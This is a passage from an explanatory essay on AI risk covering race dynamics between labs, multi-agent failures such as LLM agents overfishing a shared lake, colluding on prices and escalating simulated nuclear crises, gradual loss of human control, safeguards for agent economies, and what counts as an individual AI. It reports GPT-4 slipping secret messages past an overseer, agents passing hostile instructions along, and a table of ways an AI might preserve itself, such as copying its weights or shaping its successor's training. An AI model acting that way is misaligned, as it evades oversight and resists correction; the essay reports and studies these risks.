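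The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If each new model takes about four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The actual effect would be smaller because older models can continue the work during the wait.

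Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The report also says that both Anthropic and OpenAI described their aim as a measured pace rather than a stop. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because job applicants and customers value them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

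### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners. A government that hears that its rival is racing may start racing too, even if the claim is false.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Companies that want fewer rules have a reason to make this argument, but China may still be trying to catch up.

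The case for racing usually takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this description. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and overlook how one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If a country's choice affects its rival's, the country has to compare a world in which both race with one in which both might hold back.

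Much therefore depends on whether a rival would respond to restraint. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which assumes that at least one of them would keep developing it. The hostile reaction in the Global Times gives that assumption some support. But the plan it was reacting to included keeping chips from China, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer without chip restrictions.

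This criticism also applies to the race model. A reader who remembers only that rivals skimp on safety may conclude that everyone must hurry, but Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

### Is the restraint for show?

Companies gain from looking careful. Anthropic went public in November 2026, two months after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, and Romero notes that some people read the essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, who think government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead.

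The suspicion is strongest where a promise is easy to make and outsiders cannot check it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Their main measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the published figures, because they come from OpenAI's own code. The proposal does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

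Outside evaluators should provide a better test, since they can look at what a company does as well as what it publishes. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them all the access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks Anthropic's "race to the top" draws its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence, and that what Anthropic counts as the top is still far from safe enough.

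The delays are harder to dismiss as publicity, because a company that postpones its next model by six weeks helps its rivals, whatever its motive. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and no rival has to match it. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider such measures insufficient and have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI. An American law would be mandatory for companies in the United States, but it would not bind a developer in China.

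## What can go wrong among many AIs that no one of them intends?

Even if developers stopped racing and released only well-behaved models, those models could still do damage together. Suppose five AI agents run the fishing boats on a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can support. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 20, the lake is empty within a month.

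A much smaller excess also empties the lake. If the agents catch 11 tonnes each, they leave 45 tonnes, which grow to 90. The next month they leave 35, which grow to 70, and then 15, which grow to 30. In the fourth month, the lake holds less than the 55 tonnes they need for the same catch.

A developer who tested one of these agents alone would find nothing wrong, because if only one agent takes 20 tonnes a month, 80 are left, and the lake is full again by the next month.

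Sharing the lake also changes the agent's incentives. When stocks are low, a lone agent that leaves a tonne in the water can catch two tonnes the following month. If five agents share the lake equally, it can expect only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tonnes, so it does better to take the tonne now. The other four can make the same calculation. Over a year, each agent would catch 120 tonnes if they all held back, but only 20 if they all rushed to fish. None of them is malicious or is trying to empty the lake.

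*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models in GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery. Each group consisted of five copies of one model. The agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what everyone had taken, and could then discuss it. Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river. Each model had 15 attempts to keep a resource from running out for 12 months. GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in eight and Claude 3 Opus in seven. GPT-4 succeeded once, and several smaller models used everything up in the first month every time.

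Piatti and colleagues think most of the models failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches. The agents did better when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

Those were models from 2024, and the arithmetic should be easy for newer ones. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the main experiments and added models such as DeepSeek-V3. It found that large models could cooperate without the extra hint, and that in mixed groups they could get weaker models to do the same.

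Better arithmetic may not prevent the failures in another of Piatti and colleagues' tests. They let four copies of GPT-4o settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of successful runs fell from eight in 15 to five. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but the game gave them no way to punish it. A more capable newcomer would not necessarily behave better, because this one was following its instructions.

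### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues class the lake as conflict, a word they use more broadly than most people do. It covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one could have done better without making another worse off. They use "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goals, and "collusion" for cooperation that people do not want, as in *Colossus*.

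To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian rules require. Each model followed its own rules correctly, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters. Models without the special training failed twice.

An AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can decide later. One assistant doing this would be a nuisance, but if everyone's assistant did it, tables would be impossible to find.

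The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Economists found that profit margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to one another at drivers' expense.

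Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI agents get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could become worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own advantage.

They also list seven conditions that can lead to such failures. Most would be familiar to an economist or an engineer.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
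|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | A buyer who cannot check a used car distrusts even an honest seller |
| Network effects | A small error spreads through connected agents | One agent's false claim becomes another agent's source |
| Selection pressures | Competition rewards bad behaviour | A company keeps the sales agent that earns the most, even if it misleads customers |
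| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot get out of commitments | A system that automatically retaliates for a nuclear attack responds to a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | Someone divides a forbidden task among several models, and each sees only a harmless part |
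| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | A hostile instruction passes from one agent to the next like a virus |

### Two sellers who never speak

Some of the best experiments on collusion concern prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent could see both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had left for itself. It did not know how demand depended on price, and it could communicate with the other agent only through prices. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion that it avoid price wars or retaliate against a cheaper rival, and no mention that the rival was an AI.

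The numbers show why high prices can hold without an agreement. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the demand formula from the experiment, in which each item costs 1 to make. Two firms that each charge what is best for them in a single round will settle on a price of about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits per round:

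| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts its price to 1.65, B stays at 1.93 | 41 | 19 |

Firm A can earn an extra 7 in one round by undercutting firm B. If B then drops its price to the competitive level, A earns 22 a round instead of 34, so one round of the price war costs A more than it gained by undercutting. A firm that expects its rival to retaliate has good reason to keep its price high. Customers lose, since at the monopoly price they buy about 73 items a round instead of 94.

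Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. Agents charged more than the competitive price under both. With the version that stressed long-term profit, they earned close to what a monopoly would. They charged less with the other version, which mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. A company could therefore raise prices for its customers by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another, without anyone at the company knowing it.

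To find out why the agents kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text from other runs about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had before, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also followed each other's prices up and down, and this response faded over several rounds, as one would expect from firms that punish price cuts and reward restraint.

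In an August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results still hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. But the size of the effect varies. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 per cent of the runs with the profit-focused instructions ended above the competitive price, and only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

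A simulated market with two sellers and no new competitors favours collusion. Still, agents have found other ways to avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), each firm sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, and the agents divided the market between them.

Companies have begun to use generative AI to set real prices. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted such tools, though this does not mean that their software colludes. If it did, prosecutors might struggle to prove an offence, because competition law usually requires an agreement and these agents never make one. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing laws may not cover such cases. Fish and colleagues quote an American Justice Department official who takes a firmer line, telling companies that "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

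### Conventions, crises and a forum for agents

A group of agents can develop a preference that none of its members had. In the 2025 paper *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

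Ashery and colleagues tried this with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in populations of 24 to 200 agents. The agents came to agree on one name although no agent was in charge. Some names won much more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. A developer who checked one agent for bias would have missed the bias of the group. A committed minority that kept using a different name could convert the other agents, though how large it had to be varied greatly between models.

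The choice of name in this game has no consequences, and every population consisted of copies of one model. The result matters more if the convention concerns something like which customers to trust. An attacker who controlled a small part of a population might then be able to change the behaviour of the whole population.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In about 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in, and a threat was more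 likely to make the opponent escalate than back down.

In an earlier study described by Hammond and colleagues, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found something similar. They had AI agents run eight imaginary countries and tested five models. All five models escalated, even when the scenario began neutral and the agents had peaceful options.

Neither study shows what a government would do with AI advisers. A model that treats the exercise as a strategy game may use nuclear weapons to win, as a human player would. Twenty-one games is a small sample. But Payne's results are a reason to doubt that two cautious advisers would keep a crisis contained, because each side's threats gave the other a reason to escalate.

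Evidence from outside the laboratory is messier. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed more than 1.5 million of them. Some appeared to found a religion, and others complained about their owners. The security company Wiz later reported that about 17,000 people were behind the agents, an average of 88 accounts each, and that humans could easily post as agents. David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that, in the forum's first days, more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of the messages were exact copies of others.

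Moltbook's agents shared a website but hardly influenced one another. The roughly 1,200 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were far better organised and, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, divided the work among themselves. Sharing a task may do more than sharing a meeting place to make agents act as a group.

### Losing control without a villain

Several researchers worry about a process that is slower and harder to notice than an empty lake or a nuclear strike. Each step would look like an improvement, while people would gradually lose their influence over the result.

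*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, begins by noting that developers train AI by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can measure safety. An AI trained to reduce the count may help prevent crime, but it may also find ways to discourage victims from reporting crimes. A more capable AI can find more ways to do this.

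People will catch some of these tricks and improve the measure, and the AI will then pursue the improved measure. Christiano expects the remaining tricks to get harder to see as AI handles more of the economy and fewer people understand how it works. Reports to managers and voters could keep looking better while the things they care about get worse. No one in this scenario decides to hand over control. In the other half of the essay, some AIs do seek influence for themselves.

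Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focuses on competition between companies in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his main story, companies automate management first and then the rest of their work, because automated companies are faster and cheaper. These companies increasingly trade with one another. Their boards can no longer follow what the companies do, but profits are excellent, and a company whose board insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to competitors. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

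Critch stresses that it hardly matters which companies or AIs take part, because if one refused, another would take its place. He calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". Similarly, replacing one of the five fishing agents with a perfectly selfless one would at most delay the lake's collapse.

This leaves open why governments would allow it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve ordinary people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Even people with few formal rights can go on strike or refuse to fight. Widespread automation could remove this source of influence in four steps.

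1. Companies and governments replace people with AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply, because those that hold back fall behind.
2. More of the economy's income goes to the owners of AI and less to workers, so the state depends less on its citizens' work and on the taxes they pay from their wages.
3. Institutions that need people less pay less attention to what they want. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and advice through which people form their opinions.
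4. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they have lost much of the power to do so.

The steps reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich from automation can fund political campaigns against limits on it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many have little need for their citizens' taxes and give citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, which suggests that the result depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

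### Can people notice and correct the drift?

All three accounts assume that people will not step in effectively, yet people have stopped harmful competition many times. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies around the world competed to sell them.

People have also solved the problem of the lake. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and water for decades or even centuries. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so every boat got a turn at the best ones. Unlike the agents in GovSim, the fishers could enforce their agreement, by confronting anyone who took another's spot.

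AI might even make it easier for people to correct a loss of control. People who cannot follow what an automated company does could have their own AI explain it, and a loyal AI would warn them that they were losing influence. The early steps toward losing control do not remove anyone's right to vote or shareholders' right to dismiss a board. Anyone who forecasts that people will lose control has to explain why they would not use these powers in time.

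The history of fishing also shows how that could happen. Canada had scientists who monitored the cod off Newfoundland and a government with the authority to limit catches. In the 1980s the scientists overestimated the stock, partly because modern boats could still find cod as their numbers fell. Smaller quotas would also have eliminated jobs. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

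The cod fishery failed because it relied on a misleading measure, which is Christiano's concern, and because restraint was expensive for the people who had to choose it, which is closer to Critch's. The ozone agreement had clearer evidence behind it, and industry could develop substitutes. Correction should therefore work best against harms that are easy to see and cheap to fix. It will be harder if automation makes voters richer for years before it makes them weaker, since they would have to give up something they enjoy to prevent a harm they cannot yet see.

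The possibility of correction is a good reason to reject the view that gradual loss of control is inevitable, but it does not show that correction will come soon enough. The German petrol market is a modest example of the delay. Petrol is a simple product with publicly displayed prices, but economists took about three years to publish evidence of what the pricing software had done. None of the three accounts is supported by an experiment, so they rest on argument and on comparisons like this one.

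### Making the shared environment safe

If the harm comes from how agents interact, training each one to behave well will not be enough. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with another fishing story. A hundred boats leave harbour and hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time.

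Unlike human captains, AI agents so far face little threat of fines and have little reputation to protect. Bariach and Law compare the agents' situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people cannot rely on one another because there is no common authority. They use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose collective behaviour would remain unpredictable even if each agent were aligned separately. They want developers to take the conditions in which agents meet as seriously as the training of each model.

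Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a detailed plan for such conditions in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a network of more limited agents. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, while a coordinator combines the results in a report that none of them could have written alone. A network that could do this for nearly every kind of task would be what they call a "patchwork AGI". People might not recognise it straight away, because no single system would have passed a test for general intelligence.

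One proposed plan has four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and laws that make owners responsible for their agents. The layers back one another up only if they rarely fail together, which is harder to achieve if the same model runs both the agents and the monitors.

Most of the new ideas concern the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a market of this kind a "sandbox economy" and distinguishes sealed ones from those that exchange goods and money with the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent have an unforgeable identity that traces back to a legal owner. Before a risky job, the agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an overseer found it had been malicious or negligent. A tamper-proof log would record its actions. If transactions suddenly surged, a circuit breaker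 would slow or stop trading, as on stock exchanges during a crash.

They also propose charging agents for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching slower for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. A fee could also save the lake. With five agents, a tonne left in the water is worth only 0.4 tonnes to the agent that leaves it. If the fee for each extra tonne caught were slightly more than the value of 0.6 tonnes, an agent would gain more by leaving the fish to breed than by catching them.

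Garra's experiment provides some evidence for this approach. He tried three remedies for the high prices his agents set. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not solve the problem. A charge based on expected damages, which grew with the amount of overcharging, worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the level that theory predicts for such a market.

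Garra calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model in a simple market. A real authority would also have to work out what the competitive price should have been, which is often the hardest question in a price-fixing case.

Monitoring has limits too. Agents that keep prices high without exchanging messages leave no evidence in message logs, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to search for suspicious patterns in the transactions. Agents that do exchange messages may hide some of the content. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the weaker GPT-3.5.

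Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which they call the leakage problem. A completely sealed market would be safe but almost useless, because agents are valuable for what they do in the outside world. Every payment or email that leaves the market could also let something dangerous out. Humans could approve the important transfers, but a large network might produce far more requests than they could check.

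Safety checks also take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one, just as a cautious developer may fall behind its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They admit it is hard to estimate the risks of a complicated job in advance, and customers who cannot tell how much safer a certified agent is may choose a cheaper one without a certificate.

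These rules are easiest to impose where one company runs the platform on which the agents meet. Someone with an open-weight model and a rented server can stay off such platforms, so registration would have to provide something that agents cannot easily get elsewhere, perhaps access to payments. Banks already turn away customers who will not prove who they are, and they could do the same with agents that have no registered owner, though some fraudsters would still get through, as they do now.

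## Are copies of one model one mind or many?

Registering the owners of AIs gives people someone to sue, but it may still be unclear which AI caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing about how the law should treat AI agents, call this the question of "Which AI Did It?" A human suspect has one body for life, but AIs can be copied, split and merged, and what looks like one agent is often several copies of several models. Humans don't exist as thousands of identical copies, so neither "one" nor "many" fits the copies of a model well.

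### What copies share

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. If training left the model with the wrong date for a battle, every copy will tend to give that date. A trick that gets one copy to ignore its safety training will probably work on the others. Because copies share everything the model learned until training stopped, they are more alike than identical twins, who share genes but learn separately.

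Copies of one model do not share a context or a task. If someone mentions a peanut allergy in one conversation and then opens another, the second copy will not have that information unless the product saves notes and adds them to each new conversation.

Even two copies with the same context can give different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The differences are often small. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They then compared numerical representations of the answers' meanings, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8.

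### What counts as the individual?

Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Pando Problem* is named after an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Cutting down a trunk leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Pando is 47,000 trees if we count trunks and arguably one if we count by genes. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is at least as strange. The things he says might count as the individual include the conversation, the model, a family of models that share a name, and the character a model presents.

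The model is the simplest answer, and Kulveit thinks it is the one AI safety researchers most often assume, for example when they ask whether an AI could escape from its developer. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it in his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his three reasons. A model is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It stays the same during a conversation, while the thing people talk to changes. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would describe it.

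Another possibility is the running copy. A running copy is hard to identify with a particular machine, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip often works on many conversations at once. Philosophers therefore talk about a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. Servers around the world keep track of the cart, but shoppers can put things in it and find them there later, so it seems odd to call it unreal.

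Chalmers prefers to identify the AI with the conversation, or "thread," which he defines as a series of instances in which each receives the conversation's history from the one before. A company can switch models partway through a conversation, perhaps because a hard question needs a slower one, and the user may not notice. Unlike a virtual instance, a thread can survive the switch.

Chalmers calls these conversation partners "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can usefully interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment meets this standard. His answer therefore does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

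The same blog post argues that threads are less unified than they seem. A company could in principle switch models after every token, and the reply would probably still make sense. If so, nothing longer than the production of one token is certain to be unified. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, also doubts that anything persists. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that only the transcript and the similar weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that these links are too weak to make a lasting individual.

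Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has missed a link between the steps of a model's processing. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers representing what it has worked out, and later steps draw on those numbers as well as on the words. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin liken this to the continuity between a person's earlier and later thoughts. They also think it favours the virtual instance over the thread, because a new model cannot use the old one's stored numbers.

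This reply is only partly convincing. The stored numbers normally follow from the transcript and the weights, so a server that lost them could recalculate them. In that sense, they add nothing to the links Birch counted. But a different model would calculate different numbers from the same transcript, so Beckmann and Butlin are right that switching models breaks something.

### One model with several characters

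Beckmann and Butlin also consider the character. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being, which he calls "Aura", emerged during their long conversations with a chatbot. Other researchers have found a direction in a model's internal numbers that tracks how far the model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. In an Aura-like conversation, the model moves steadily along that direction.

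In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and shifted the numbers stored from the model's earlier replies back towards the assistant, leaving the transcript unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that a character has a cause inside the model and is more than a reader's impression.

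If the character is the individual, one conversation can contain two individuals, one replacing the other when the character changes. Alternatively, the helpful assistant could be a single individual that appears in millions of conversations. One problem with counting two individuals in a conversation is that the new character starts with all of the old one's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but the usual view is that the same man survived with a different personality.

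Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views, and they allow that none may be clearly correct. In practice, which answer is useful depends on the problem. An engineer who wants to remove a fault from every copy has to think about the model, where the fault is. A customer who received bad advice needs the record of one conversation.

### What would an AI have to save?

The choice matters more if AIs ever act to preserve themselves, because each candidate would survive in a different way.

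| The individual | What would end it | How it might preserve itself | What would count as cooperating with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Deleting or greatly changing the weights | Copying its weights to another computer | Any two copies helping each other |
| The running copy | Ending the conversation or switching models | Avoiding both | Its earlier steps helping its later ones |
| The conversation | Losing the history | Saving the transcript for any model to continue | Different models continuing the same conversation |
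| The character | Training it away | Getting someone to train another model to imitate it | Copies with the same character helping each other, even if they run on different models |
| The model family | The developer abandoning it | Influencing how its successor is trained | Old and new versions helping each other |

Nothing in the table implies that AIs want to survive. But safety measures that suit one row may be useless for another. A developer worried about the first row will watch for large files leaving its data centre. This might miss a character, which could leave as ordinary text in conversations that users save and later use to train an open-weight model.

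Kulveit asked GPT-4.5 to write stories about such possibilities. In one, an AI tells a user that it isn't asking anyone to steal its weights, because its identity lies in its conversations with the user. It offers to help write a program that would generate more training data about its personality. Kulveit takes the stories as some evidence that models can think this way. They are weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted, since he admits that GPT-4.5's context was full of speculation about AI identity.

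Closing a chat window would matter little to an AI that identified with its model, but it might be the end of one that identified with the running copy. An AI of the second kind would have a reason to keep the user talking, though it might have little reason to resist its model's retirement next year. One reader of Kulveit's essay suggested that safety researchers try to influence what AIs identify with, and perhaps get them to identify with people too. Nobody yet knows how reliably training could shape what an AI identifies with.

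### When copies check one another

Whatever the right answer about minds, shared weights cause a practical problem when people use copies to check one another's work.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults and three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so about one fault gets through. If they all miss the same faults, an example of correlated failure, 100 get through, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

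Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose none of the reviewers can see 50 of the faults, and each independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950, so each still misses 100 in total. The chance that all three miss any given one of those 950 is about 0.015 per cent, so together they catch nearly all of them. But the 50 invisible faults remain even if ten more reviewers of the same kind are hired, and that is fifty times as many as three independent reviewers would miss.

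Copies are still useful as reviewers when a mistake comes from the context. A copy that spent hours writing a program may be misled by an assumption it made at the start, and a fresh copy without that history can notice the error. HAL's twin in *2001* caught HAL's mistake even though the two computers had the same design. Fresh copies help much less when the mistake comes from the weights.

### Do different models fail separately?

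The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different these models are, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong.

| | HELM | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
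| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, in practice | 60% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did models with the same basic design. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

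Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Part of that difference is reasonable, since competent recruiters would also agree about many unsuitable candidates. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low would have few chances of an interview elsewhere.

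The percentages for shared wrong answers count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't mean that models fail on the same questions 60 per cent of the time. Models can also easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose, and human candidates fall for the same ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures both kinds of overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

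Yet on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. When most of them agreed on a wrong answer, though, nobody could tell from the answers alone which model to believe. A group of models is therefore more promising for finding faults than for voting, because a correct minority loses a vote, but a reviewer that spots a fault can point it out for someone to check.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all the models gave the same wrong answer. A few may have a mistake in the answer key, but if the models had failed independently, there should have been almost no questions that every model got wrong.

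### Similar answers to open questions

Similarity is harder to measure when there is no correct answer. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to open-ended questions and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. Two models from Alibaba produced exactly the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues named this sameness the "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thinking more uniform.

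A follow-up has weakened their case. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same question will look somewhat alike because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate sameness. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

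Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the question about time with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the models also produced 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt was enough to make the answers more varied, which suggests that the models can produce other answers but tend not to.

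Neither study put its questions to people as well, so neither can show that the models are more alike than human writers, many of whom would also think of a river. Kim and colleagues cite work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models' answers are more alike, but how much more is uncertain.

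### Traits that pass between related models

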